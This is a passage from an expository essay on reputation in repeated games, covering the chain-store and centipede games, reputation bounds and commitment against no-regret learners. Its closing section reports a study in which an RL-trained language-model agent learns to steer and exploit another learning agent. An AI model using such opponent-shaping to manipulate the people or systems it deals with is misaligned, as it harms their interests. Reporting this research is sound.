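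| 2 | Ordinary | 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | Ordinary | 4 | 3, 4 |

One version of the model has only the first three states, and state 3 is both true and very likely. In state 3, Row is ordinary and Column knows it. But Row cannot rule out state 2, in which Column is unsure whether Row is a tit-for-tat player. Row therefore has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, as in the main model.

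Column knows that Row is only imitating a tit-for-tat player, but has a reason to act as if it were unsure. If Column defected at a point where an unsure Column would have cooperated, Row would realise that Column knew. Neither would then have a reason to keep pretending, so both would defect until the end.

When state 4 is added and is both true and very likely, Row also knows that Column knows Row is ordinary. But Column thinks the state might be 3, in which case Row would not know this and would still hope to deceive Column. So Column pretends to be deceived, and Row keeps imitating tit-for-tat although it knows that Column is pretending. They cooperate until near the end even though both know that Row is ordinary.

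More states can be added in the same way, each with one more layer of knowledge. Kreps and colleagues conclude that cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as it is not common knowledge that Row is not a tit-for-tat player. They do not prove this for the extra states or work out how long the game would have to be. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar conclusion in their version of the chain-store game, where some doubt about whether every firm is fully rational can be enough to cause price wars, even if every firm is.

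### Doubts about when the game ends

Backward induction also requires common knowledge of which round is the last. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games*, proved that cooperation is possible if this assumption fails very slightly, even without committed players. In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the players always know the number of rounds *T* to within one. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, and this knowledge is shared to a depth of ε*T* layers. If *T* is 1,000 and ε is 1%, then with 99% probability both players know the length, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for ten layers, while backward induction over 1,000 rounds needs about a thousand layers.

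Under Neyman's result, any outcome, including constant defection, can be approximated if the game's payoffs allow it and it gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. Cooperation is therefore possible but not guaranteed, whereas the possibility of a tit-for-tat player makes it unavoidable in a long enough game.

*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke, 2012) uses a simple design to remove common knowledge of the end. One player is told the true number of rounds and the other a number that is five too low, and neither knows which of them has the true one. A player who is told 10 knows that the game lasts either 10 or 15 rounds. If it lasts 15, the partner was told 15 and thinks it may last 20. A partner who was told 20 would allow for 25, and so on. Both players know that the game will end, and each knows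 that the other knows this, but there is no round that both can treat as the last for backward induction. Constant defection is an equilibrium outcome, and so is cooperation until the second-last round.

*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) gives a more familiar example. Two partners each know when they will leave but not when the other will, and the partnership ends when the first one leaves. A partner with two rounds to go does better to work once more than to stop, because the other partner probably plans to stay longer and will keep working next round only if both work now.

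When *a* = 2, *b* = −1 and the two leaving dates are independent, it is an equilibrium for each partner to cooperate until their own last round if the chance that both stay for another round is at least one half. This strategy fails if the probability that the partners leave at the same time is one third or more. Salmi proves that other strategies, in which partners begin to defect at random as their exit approaches, can still sustain cooperation for most of a long partnership. This holds for almost any probability below one that they leave together.

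### What disclosure changes

These results matter to platform operators who want to tell players whom they are facing. Suppose Row and Column are both people, but Column suspects Row may be a tit-for-tat bot. The operator privately tells Column that Row is a person. Column now knows the truth, but Row does not know that Column knows, so they are in state 3. If the operator then privately tells Row about the message to Column, they are in state 4. Each further private message adds a layer of knowledge, but no finite number of them produces common knowledge. Row would still have a reason to imitate a bot, even if bots were the only source of doubt.

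*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) uses a card game to show why such layers of knowledge matter. One player wants to give another a hint, but a third player will see it and may draw the wrong conclusion about her own card. She will draw the right one if she knows the first player's strategy, but the first player cannot safely give the hint without knowing that she knows it.

If the operator instead tells both players together that neither is a bot, and both believe it, this becomes common knowledge at once. Cooperation that depended on the suspicion of bots should then disappear, leaving both players worse off. Salmi similarly suggests that organisations about to restructure may preserve teamwork for longer by telling employees individually rather than all together, because each remains unsure whether the others have heard the same thing.

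Even a public announcement that both players are human may have less effect than this suggests, because it only rules out bots. A person can also be committed to tit-for-tat or value cooperation, and an operator cannot certify that a person is rational in the sense the theory requires. As long as players have such doubts about each other, the announcement does not restore common knowledge that both are rational.

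If Row really is a tit-for-tat bot, telling Column so privately is enough. The bot does not reason about what Column knows, so further layers of knowledge about knowledge don't matter. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1, Column will cooperate in every round except the last.

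## How a small doubt changes the chain-store and centipede games

The tit-for-tat theorem limits the length of the last, uncooperative phase of a repeated prisoner's dilemma but does not describe what the players do in it. The chain-store game is simpler because only the store has a reputation and each competitor acts once, so Kreps and Wilson could solve it exactly, including its final phase.

In their version, competitors are unsure of the store's payoffs. With probability 1 − δ the store is ordinary and has the usual rescaled payoffs: *a* if a competitor stays out, 0 for accommodating and −1 for fighting. With probability δ the store is a fighter, which gets 0 for fighting and −1 for accommodating, so it fights every entry, including the last.

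### Working back from the last town

The competitors are numbered backwards, so competitor 1 is the last, and *p* is the store's current reputation for being a fighter. A competitor that enters gets *b* if the store doesn't fight and *b* − 1 if it does. Staying out gives 0, so a competitor enters if it thinks the probability of a fight is below *b*.

In the last town only a fighter fights, so competitor 1 enters if *p* is below *b*.

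In the town before, an ordinary store might fight to keep competitor 1 out. The fight costs 1 and success is worth *a*, which is more than 1. If *p* is already above *b*, the store fights, because this preserves its reputation and competitor 1 stays out. If *p* is below *b*, neither of the two simple plans works:

- If an ordinary store always fought, a fight would tell competitor 1 nothing. Competitor 1 would enter anyway, and the store would have lost 1 for no benefit.
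- If an ordinary store never fought, a fight would prove that the store was a fighter. Competitor 1 would stay out, so an ordinary store would do better to fight after all.

So the store has to randomise, and it fights with the probability at which a fight raises its reputation to exactly *b*. Competitor 1 is then indifferent, and in equilibrium it stays out with probability 1/*a*. Fighting loses the store 1 and gains it an expected *a* × 1/*a* = 1, so the store is also indifferent and willing to randomise.

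By Bayes' rule, the reputation after a fight is *p* divided by the total probability of a fight. For this reputation to equal *b*, the total probability must be *p*/*b*. Competitor 2 enters if *p*/*b* is less than *b*, or equivalently, if *p* is less than *b*².

The same steps work for every earlier town. With *n* competitors left and a reputation below *b*ⁿ⁻¹, an ordinary store fights with the probability *f* that lifts its reputation to *b*ⁿ⁻¹:

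$$P(\text{fight})=\frac{p}{b^{\,n-1}},\qquad f=\frac{(1-b^{\,n-1})\,p}{(1-p)\,b^{\,n-1}}.$$

Competitor *n* stays out if the store's reputation *p* is above *b*ⁿ and enters if it is below. If *p* is at least *b*ⁿ⁻¹, an ordinary store is certain to fight. If a store accommodates even once, it reveals that it is ordinary, so its reputation falls to zero and every later competitor enters.

### A store with a 1% reputation

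In the table, *b* = 0.5 and the prior is 1%. The store faces an entry in each of the last six towns and fights every time. The row for competitor 7 shows what would happen if that competitor entered, which it does not do in equilibrium.

| Competitors left | Stays out if reputation is above | Store's reputation | Probability of a fight | Probability that an ordinary store fights | Reputation after a fight |
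|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.8% | 1% | 64% | 64% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1% | 32% | 31% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 50% | 48% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 50% | 47% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 43% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Competitor 7 stays out because a 64% chance of a price war is too high. An ordinary store would certainly fight any earlier competitor that entered. Only the last six competitors ever have reason to enter, whether the chain has 20 towns or 20,000. With a prior of 10%, only the last three would, and with 0.1%, the last nine.

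Competitors stay out until the last six towns because even an ordinary store would fight to protect its small reputation. The store therefore fights no one before then, and its reputation stays at 1%. With Selten's original payoffs and 20 towns, an ordinary store earns 5 in each of the first 14. In the last six it expects a total of 12, the same as if it accommodated everyone. Its expected total is 82, compared with 40 under backward induction.

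A shorter argument shows why the number of competitors tempted to enter cannot grow with the length of the game. A competitor enters only if it thinks the probability of a fight is at most *b*. If the store fights, its reputation is divided by that probability, so with *b* = 0.5 it at least doubles. Starting from 1%, six doublings give 64%, and nobody enters against a store that is at least 64% likely to fight. A store that fights every entry therefore faces at most six entries.

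This equilibrium is nearly the only one. Kreps and Wilson found an exception with two towns, *b* = 0.5 and a prior of two-thirds. In it, even a fighter accommodates the first competitor, because the second would take a fight as evidence of weakness and lower the store's reputation from two-thirds to one quarter. They excluded such cases by requiring that a fight never lowers a reputation. All remaining sequential equilibria lead to the same play, unless the prior falls exactly on one of the thresholds.

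The result requires a store that cares enough about later towns. An ordinary store gives way at the first entry if it values profit in the next town at less than 1/(*a* + 1) of the same profit now. With *a* = 1.5 this limit is 40%, so only a very impatient store would fail to defend its reputation.

### When the competitor may be tough too

This equilibrium stays the same if the store faces one competitor 20 times instead of 20 competitors once each, as long as the competitor's payoffs are known. Kreps and Wilson also let the competitor have a reputation. With a small probability γ it is tough, meaning it gains from entering even when the store fights. An ordinary competitor may now keep entering to look tough, while an ordinary store keeps fighting to look like a fighter. Both lose money until one of them gives in.

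Kreps and Wilson solved a version of this contest in which time runs continuously. The two sides are evenly matched when

$$\gamma=\delta^{\,c},\qquad c=\frac{b}{(1-b)\,a}.$$

With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5, a store with a 1% reputation is evenly matched with a competitor with a 4.6% reputation. The store needs less reputation because it gains 1.5 times as much from winning as it loses from fighting, while the competitor's gain and loss are equal.

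Suppose both reputations start at 1%. The competitor is behind, and it stays out from the start about 78% of the time. If it does enter, its reputation jumps to 4.6%, and each side then has a small chance of giving in at every moment. The contest can last for up to 99% of the available time. If the competitor's payoffs were known, there would be no fight until the very end, so adding a small doubt about them can turn deterrence with little fighting into a long and damaging fight.

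### Stores that follow a rule

Kreps and Wilson's fighter is a payoff type that profits from price wars, and a reader could reasonably ask why any firm would. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) don't assume such a firm in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. Their maximising store always loses by fighting in a single town, but competitors think there is a small probability that the store is a commitment type, which follows a fixed rule of either fighting every entry or accommodating every entry.

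Milgrom and Roberts offer several reasons for the doubt. The store may have committed in advance to fighting. The towns may be part of a larger game that the competitors can't see. A firm consists of many people with different aims and information, and their joint decisions need not maximise anything.

They also let costs vary. The store privately knows how much a price war costs it, and each competitor privately knows what it could earn elsewhere. This removes the need to randomise. In each town, a store fights if its cost is below a cut-off, which falls towards the end, when fewer towns are left to protect. Later competitors who see a fight therefore learn that the store's costs are low or that it follows the fighting rule. Some competitors have such poor alternatives that they enter even when they expect a fight. Milgrom and Roberts prove that this is the only sequential equilibrium, without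 assuming that fights never lower a reputation.

They also calculate how many entries a store would have to fight if it never gave way. Suppose each competitor gets 0 if the store fights, 1 if it accommodates, and more than 0.75 by staying out. A competitor then enters only if the chance of a fight is below one quarter, so each fight at least quadruples the probability that the store follows the fighting rule. If that probability starts at about one in a thousand, the store faces at most four entries, however many towns there are. The limit is nine if it starts at one in a million and 14 if it starts at one in a billion.

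As the probability of the fighting rule approaches zero, so does the chance that an ordinary store fights, which brings the store's behaviour closer to Selten's backward-induction solution. The competitors' response to a fight does not get closer to that solution, because a fight would still deter the next competitor with a probability that does not approach zero.

Milgrom and Roberts challenged the argument, made by many economists, that firms would not use price wars to keep out rivals because the wars lose money and the rivals know that they are temporary. If Milgrom and Roberts are right, competition authorities should not use that argument to dismiss an accusation against a firm that serves several similar markets. They should also expect to see few price wars, since an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. This makes the theory hard to check against market records, because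 a market may have no price wars either when the threat works or when nobody ever made it.

### The centipede game with altruists

In the centipede game both players can have a reputation, and what they want is to look generous. The simplest version of the altruist in McKelvey and Palfrey's model is a player who always passes. Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in the magazine of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), gives the payoffs of their four-move game in dollars:

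| If play ends when … | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Bob takes at move 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Bob passes at move 4 | 6.40 | 1.60 |

Each pass doubles both amounts and lets the other player have the larger one. A selfish Bob takes at move 4, because 3.20 is more than 1.60. At move 3 a selfish Ann can take 1.60. If she passes, she gets 6.40 from an altruist and 0.80 from a selfish Bob. With *r* as the probability that Bob is an altruist, she passes if

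$$6.40\,r+0.80\,(1-r)\geq 1.60,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad r\geq\tfrac{1}{7}.$$

If a player passes at move 1 or 2 and the other player takes next, the player who passed gets half as much as they would have by taking. If the other player also passes and the player then takes, they get four times as much. So passing is worthwhile if the other player will pass with a probability of at least 1/7.

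Suppose each player starts with the same probability *q* of being an altruist, and *q* is below 1/7. At move 2 a selfish Bob is in the position of the ordinary store. If he always passed, a selfish Ann would learn nothing and take at move 3. If he never passed, a pass would prove that he was an altruist, Ann would pass at move 3, and he would wish he had passed. He therefore randomises so that a pass raises his reputation to exactly 1/7. This requires the total probability of a pass at move 2 to be *q* divided by 1/7, or 7*q*. At move 1 a selfish Ann passes if 7*q* is at least 1/7, so a *q* of 1/49, or about 2%, is enough.

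With a prior of 5%, the game goes as follows:

| Move | Chance that the mover is an altruist | A selfish player passes | Total chance of a pass | Share of all games that end here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ann) | 5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 (Bob) | 5% | 32% | 35% | 65% |
| 3 (Ann) | 5% | 10% | 14% | 30% |
| 4 (Bob) | 14% | 0% | 14% | 4.3% |

The remaining 0.7% of games end with a pass at move 4. Ann's first pass doesn't change her reputation, because a selfish Ann is as likely to pass as an altruist. Bob's pass raises the probability that he is an altruist from 5% to 1/7, which leaves a selfish Ann indifferent between taking and passing at move 3. She then passes just often enough to make a selfish Bob indifferent at move 2. A selfish Ann can expect $0.69 from the game and a selfish Bob $0.80, instead of the $0.40 and $0.10 they would get if Ann took at once.

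A smaller doubt has much less effect in such a short game. With a prior of 1%, Ann passes at move 1 only 7% of the time. But as in the chain-store game, a longer game needs less doubt. Two extra moves on the same payoff scale divide the required prior by seven, so in a six-move game a prior of 1/343, or about 0.3%, is enough for a pass at move 1.

### What people did

McKelvey and Palfrey recruited 138 students from Caltech and Pasadena City College, who played over a computer network for real money. Each student was either a first mover or a second mover for the whole session and met every player in the other role exactly once. This stopped them from using what they had learned about a particular opponent, so they could build a reputation only within a single game. Some sessions used six moves or higher stakes.

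According to Engineering & Science, only one of the 138 players took the money at every opportunity. Most people passed on their first move, then became more likely to take with every turn, and most games ended after one or two passes. Someone who always took the first 40 cents would have earned $7 over ten games, including the $3 fee for showing up, while one student left with $75.

Nine students, 6.5% of the total, passed at every opportunity, so a selfish player who suspected one opponent in 20 of being an altruist would not have been far wrong. The 5% calculation also gets the broad pattern right, with 95% of games ending after one or two passes. But it predicts that nobody takes at move 1, and a minority did. It makes taking equally likely at moves 3 and 4, whereas the students took more often with each turn. It also doesn't explain why later games in a session ended sooner, as people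 who had lost out by passing began to take earlier. Some students also showed no clear pattern.

McKelvey and Palfrey therefore added random errors to the model, and with both altruists and errors, its predictions came close to the students' choices. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment (2015)* repeated the experiment, again with ten rounds and anonymous opponents, and found that play moved towards immediate taking somewhat faster than in the original.

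The constant-sum experiments removed the altruist's reason to pass. The two pots started equal, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger. More than half of the games still went past the first move. The students then began taking much more quickly than before, and all the games ended early.

The payoffs help explain the difference. If each pot starts at $1, a first mover who passes gets $0.75 if the other player takes next, and about $1.44 if the other player passes and the first mover then takes. Passing is worthwhile only if the other player passes at least 36% of the time, compared with 14% in the game where the pots double.

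Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey then tried a quantal response model without altruists, in which players expect each other to make errors. Engineering & Science reports that the model agreed with both sets of experiments. A selfish player in this model may still pass early on, hoping that the opponent will make a mistake later. The player is still uncertain about the opponent, but about their competence instead of their kindness. This explanation is simpler than using altruists to explain the first game and something else to explain the second, though it does not show that the nine students who always passed were making mistakes.

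### Changing the opponent

If people pass because of whom they might be facing, they should play differently when the opponent changes. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) tested this with chess players and students. Chess players facing each other usually took at the first move, and students took much earlier against chess players than against other students. Being paired with a chess player does not make a student better at backward induction, so the change in students' play points to a change in what they expect. The games between chess players are harder to interpret, because chess players may differ from students both in how well they reason and in what they expect of each other.

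In Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011), chess players almost never took at the first move of the centipede game, although many of them could solve other games by backward induction. This is evidence against the idea that people pass only because they cannot work out the solution. Beliefs may still matter, since a strong reasoner should pass when the other player is likely to pass. But knowing that an opponent plays chess does not reliably make players expect immediate taking. The players may also have passed because they liked seeing the total grow, and their choices alone cannot rule this out.

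A cleaner test would use people who understand the game and vary only what they know about the opponent. Rampal (2016), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, did this with experienced players of a different game, in which players alternate moves, the winner takes everything and one strategy is sure to win. The subjects knew that strategy. Some learned directly how experienced their opponent was, while others only watched the opponent play against a computer. Both groups were more likely to give up the sure win and try for a higher payoff when the opponent seemed inexperienced. They departed from a solution they understood because they doubted that their opponent understood it.

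## What a reputation is worth against opponents who learn

Kreps and Wilson could work out the chain-store game town by town because it is simple and has an end. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a result that doesn't require the game to be simple or to end. They asked how badly a patient player could do in any equilibrium, without solving for the equilibria.

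In their setting, one long-lived player meets an endless series of opponents, who each play once and know all the earlier moves. Mailath and Samuelson use the example of a firm that sells to one customer at a time (the firm's payoff comes first):

| | Customer buys custom product | Customer buys standard product |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm makes a high effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm makes a low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

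In a single sale, low effort is better for the firm whatever the customer buys, so the customer buys the standard product and the firm gets 1. If the firm could publicly commit to high effort, customers would buy the custom product and the firm would get 2, which is its Stackelberg payoff when it must commit to one action. If it could commit to choosing high effort at random just over half the time, it would get almost 2.5, because customers prefer the custom product whenever the chance of high effort is above one half.

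The firm values a payoff in the next sale at δ times the same payoff now, so a patient firm has a δ close to one. If everyone knows that a patient firm is ordinary, its average payoff in equilibrium can be anything from 1 to 2. Now suppose customers think there is some chance, however small, that the firm always puts in high effort. Levine and Fudenberg proved that an ordinary firm, if it is patient enough, then gets an average payoff close to 2 or higher in every Nash equilibrium. This holds even if customers think other types are possible too.

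### Counting the doubters

To prove this, suppose that an ordinary firm makes a high effort in every sale. Let μ be its reputation for being the committed type, and let *h* be the probability of high effort that the next customer expects, allowing for both types. The committed type is certain to make a high effort, so by Bayes' rule the reputation after the sale is

$$\mu'=\frac{\mu}{h}.$$

The reputation never falls, because *h* is at most one. A customer who buys the standard product must think that *h* is at most one half, so the reputation at least doubles after that sale. Since a probability cannot exceed one, this can happen only a limited number of times. If the threshold is *q* instead of one half and the prior is μ₀, the number *k* of such customers satisfies

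$$\frac{\mu_0}{q^{\,k}}\leq 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k\leq\frac{\ln\mu_0}{\ln q}.$$

With a prior of 1% and a threshold of 0.5, the limit is 6.6, so at most six customers buy the standard product. This matches the six competitors who were tempted to enter in the finite chain-store game with the same prior and threshold.

The proof doesn't establish when the six doubters arrive. At worst they come first, and the firm gets 0 six times and 2 from then on, for a discounted average of 2δ⁶. An ordinary firm must get at least this much in equilibrium, because otherwise it would switch to constant high effort. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, states the general version of this bound.

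| δ | Lowest average payoff with a 1% prior | With a prior of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 1.88 | 1.65 |
| 0.999 | 1.99 | 1.96 |

The 0.27 doesn't help the firm, which can always get 1 by making a low effort. But even a one-in-a-million chance is worth a lot to a patient firm, because it only raises the number of doubters from six to 19. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, adds that the players need not be in equilibrium, as long as customers respond optimally to some strategy an ordinary firm might have and the firm responds optimally to them.

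The argument requires that players who doubt an opponent still get to see what the opponent does. In this example, customers learn how much effort the firm made even if they bought the standard product. But a lender who refuses a loan never finds out whether the borrower would have repaid it, so an honest borrower may never get the chance to build a reputation. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result must be modified when the players do not move at the same time, because different strategies can then look the same to an observer.

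The firm must also last until its opponents stop doubting it. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games that the players' actions can end early, as when a central bank is toppled. If the game is likely to end while opponents still have doubts, little can be said about whether a reputation will form.

### Opponents who are patient too

A customer who buys only once cares about the firm's effort today, but a returning customer also cares how the firm will react to today's purchase. Customers may not be able to tell that reaction from a record of high effort.

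Suppose the same customer returns every day. She has always bought the standard product and the firm has always made a high effort, so she gets 2 a day. She could get 3 by buying the custom product, but she may suspect that the firm would then make a low effort forever. In that case she would get 3 once and at most 1 a day afterwards, so if she is patient she keeps buying the standard product. More days of high effort will not change her mind, because a firm that would respond this way to the custom purchase would also make a high effort until then.

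*Reputation in perturbed repeated games* proves that a player who might be committed to one action is still guaranteed a minimum payoff against a long-lived opponent, but that this minimum is generally lower than Levine and Fudenberg's. Wolitzky describes an extreme case, due to Cripps and Thomas, in which two equally patient players each get 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Each might be committed to B, yet some equilibria give both almost nothing. Convincing the other player may take so many rounds of choosing B that the delay uses up most of the gain.

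The guarantee holds again if the opponent has no worse punishment to fear. A competitor facing a store that fights would do better to stay out and get 0, and the store cannot push it below 0 except by fighting its entry. This helps explain why the chain-store result still holds when the store faces the same competitor in every town.

Noise can also help a player who is much more patient than the opponent. If the customer sometimes receives the custom product by accident, she sees how the firm reacts and can learn its whole strategy, not just what it does when she buys the standard product.

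### Why reputations fade

Noise causes a different problem when customers cannot observe effort and see only reviews. Suppose reviews are good 80% of the time after high effort and 40% after low effort. Customers must punish bad reviews to give the firm a reason to work, but even a hard-working firm gets some. If everyone knows that the firm is ordinary, it can therefore earn at most 1.5 in equilibrium, however patient it is. A small chance that the firm is a committed type still raises this to nearly 2 for a patient firm, as Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1992.

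This reputation does not last, because customers eventually become almost certain that an ordinary firm is ordinary. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved this in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*. The proof requires that every review is possible whether or not the firm works, that enough reviews would reveal how often it works, and that it would gain in a single sale by breaking the commitment.

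After a long good record, one more bad review hardly changes what customers believe, so the firm loses almost nothing by saving effort. Customers know this and expect an ordinary firm to slacken now and then, so reviews still carry some information about whether a firm is ordinary or committed. Suppose customers correctly expect an ordinary firm to make a low effort in one sale out of ten. It then gets good reviews 76% of the time, compared with 80% for a committed firm. If its reputation is 50%, a bad review lowers it to 45% and a good one raises it to 51%. An ordinary firm's reputation typically falls from 50% to 1% after about 960 sales.

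If customers could see effort directly, a reputation for high effort could last forever. A single lapse would prove that the firm was ordinary, so the firm would have a strong reason never to lapse.

The fading doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which concerns the firm's average payoff from the start. With δ = 0.99, the first 500 sales make up 99% of that average, so the firm loses little if its reputation is gone after 960. The thousandth customer, however, could not rely on that reputation. Cripps and colleagues point out that the long run also matters to researchers, who often study relationships without knowing when those relationships began.

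A mistake about how a committed firm would perform can also hurt the firm. In *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026), customers expect slightly too much of a committed firm. With the numbers above, they might expect it to get good reviews 81% of the time. No firm can do better than 80%, so even a perfect record of effort eventually counts against it. Vong proves that a very patient firm then loses the benefit of the reputation and again gets at most 1.5, however small the mistake.

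However, this takes more patience when the mistake is smaller. If customers expect an ordinary firm to work just as hard, a hard-working firm would need about 14,000 sales for its reputation to fall from 50% to 1%. For a firm with δ = 0.99, the fall comes far too late to matter. The damage also depends on the commitment. If the committed type works two-thirds of the time, a firm can meet a standard one percentage point too high by working 69% of the time, and it gets a reputation for doing so.

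### Replacing the player

Cripps and colleagues concluded that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing customers' doubt. The player's type could, for example, change from time to time without anyone noticing. Mailath and Samuelson had used changing types in a 2001 model, and *Impermanent types and permanent reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) shows what such changes guarantee.

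Suppose there is a 1% chance before each sale that the firm gets a new owner, who is the committed type with probability 1%. The firm's reputation is then always at least 0.01%, however bad its record, because the owner might be new. Starting from 0.01%, the counting argument allows about 13 doubters instead of six, ignoring the small chance of further changes of owner. An ordinary firm can therefore rebuild its reputation after any history.

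Replacement must not be too frequent, because past behaviour would then be weak evidence about the current owner. Ekmekci and colleagues show that the firm's guaranteed payoff approaches the Stackelberg payoff if replacement becomes rare and the firm becomes patient at suitable rates, for example when sales follow each other very quickly.

A firm can also rebuild its reputation if customers see only a limited number of past periods, as in a model by Liu and Skrzypacz that Wolitzky describes. A firm with a clean record over those periods exploits its customers, slowly regains their trust, and exploits them again once they can no longer see the earlier offence.

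An AI company that updates its model without notice is like the firm that changes hands. If the chance of an update is 5% each month, there is only a 54% chance that the model that produced a year-old record is still in use. A service with a bad record can therefore recover.

The comparison is imperfect because the theory assumes that replacements happen at random, whereas a company may be more likely to replace a model that has behaved badly. The new model may also resemble the old one because the same people trained it. The company itself stays the same, so users may learn more from how it has handled past updates than from the record of any one model.

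### Committing against a learning algorithm

The customers so far have been Bayesians who thought from the start that the firm might be committed. A learning algorithm may have no beliefs about types and instead favour actions that have earned it high payoffs, but commitment can still be effective against such an algorithm.

Let *r*ₜ(*i*) be what action *i* would have earned in round *t*, and let *i*ₜ be the action the learner took. Its regret after *T* rounds is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout:

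$$\text{regret}=\max_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[r_t(i)-r_t(i_t)\bigr].$$

A no-regret algorithm keeps this growing more slowly than *T*, so the average regret per round goes to zero. Swap regret is a stricter test. It takes all the rounds in which the learner played a given action and asks whether another action would have done better in those rounds:

$$\text{swap regret}=\max_\pi\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[r_t(\pi(i_t))-r_t(i_t)\bigr],$$

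where π can replace each action with any other.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a strategic player can get almost its Stackelberg payoff per round against any no-regret learner. This holds if, for each of the learner's actions, no mixture of its other actions always does at least as well. The player commits to a mixture of its own actions that makes the desired response clearly the best one. Any other response then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can't choose one very often.

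If the customer is an algorithm whose regret is at most 200 after 10,000 sales, the firm can choose how much effort to make:

| Share of sales with high effort | What the customer loses by buying standard | Most standard purchases | Firm's average payoff is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 200 | 1.96 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 1,000 | 2.20 |
| 52% | 0.04 | 5,000 | 1.48 |

At 52%, the custom product is only slightly better, so the algorithm might buy the standard product half the time with little regret. As the game gets longer, the average regret shrinks, so the firm can move closer to 50% and its average payoff approaches 2.5.

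It cannot get more than 2.5 in the long run, because the customer has only two actions. Deng and colleagues proved that the Stackelberg payoff is also the limit when the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, or when the learner has no swap regret. Otherwise a strategic player can sometimes do better, as in this game, which is theirs apart from the 0.01 (Row's payoff first):

| | Left | Middle | Right |
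|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Row's Stackelberg payoff is 0. Row would like Column to play Right while Row plays Bottom, but Column prefers Middle if Row plays Bottom more than half the time.

Now suppose Column learns by playing whichever action would have earned the most so far. Row plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. Over the first half, Left would have earned Column 5 in total, Right 0 and Middle −500. Once Row switches, Left's total falls below Right's within a few rounds, and Column moves to Right. Middle is now the better choice in every round, but it needs the whole second half to make up its earlier losses, so Column keeps playing Right. Row gets 2 per round for about 495 rounds, which averages almost 1 per round over the whole game.

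Column ends up with about 0, and no single action would have earned more over the 1,000 rounds, so it has almost no regret. But it would have earned about 495 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right, which counts as swap regret. Several common no-regret algorithms, including multiplicative weights, rely on past totals in this way and have the same weakness.

A learner without swap regret avoids the trap. If it plays Right in many rounds, Right must be close to the best response to Row's average play in those rounds. Row therefore gets about as much as it would by committing to that average, and no commitment gives Row more than its Stackelberg payoff. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that for any algorithm that fails to keep swap regret low, there is a game in which a strategic player gets substantially more than its Stackelberg payoff.

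Later work has found limits to this protection. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) confirms that a learner without swap regret can't be manipulated in the long run, but shows that the strategic player's advantage may disappear very slowly. It also reports a 2025 result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues that low swap regret is not enough in games with private information or in games with several moves in sequence, such as the centipede.

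A strategic player may not get its Stackelberg payoff when it faces more than one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which the player gets less against two no-regret learners. The Stackelberg payoff is calculated by assuming that the learners will settle into a Nash equilibrium with each other, but no-regret learning does not ensure this. The strategic player is guaranteed only the payoff it would get if the learners coordinated their choices in a way that is worse for it.

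### Shaping how a language model learns

Row's plan against the three-action learner works because Row knows how Column learns. In opponent shaping, a program finds such a plan by trial and error while its opponent is also learning. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* with two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model from Google.

Both copies learned through reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make rewarded choices more likely. The ordinary learner saw the rules and the last pair of moves. After every 20-round game, it updated its weights to earn more per game, treating its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. The other copy, the shaper, also saw how often each pair of moves had occurred. It updated its weights only after five games in a row, to increase its total reward over the five. It could therefore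 learn to accept a lower reward in one game if this changed how its opponent played in the next.

After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives the average payoffs per round:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
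| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, each player wants to go straight while the other swerves. The shaper made its opponent swerve. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hares, while the shaper always got its opponent to hunt the stag.

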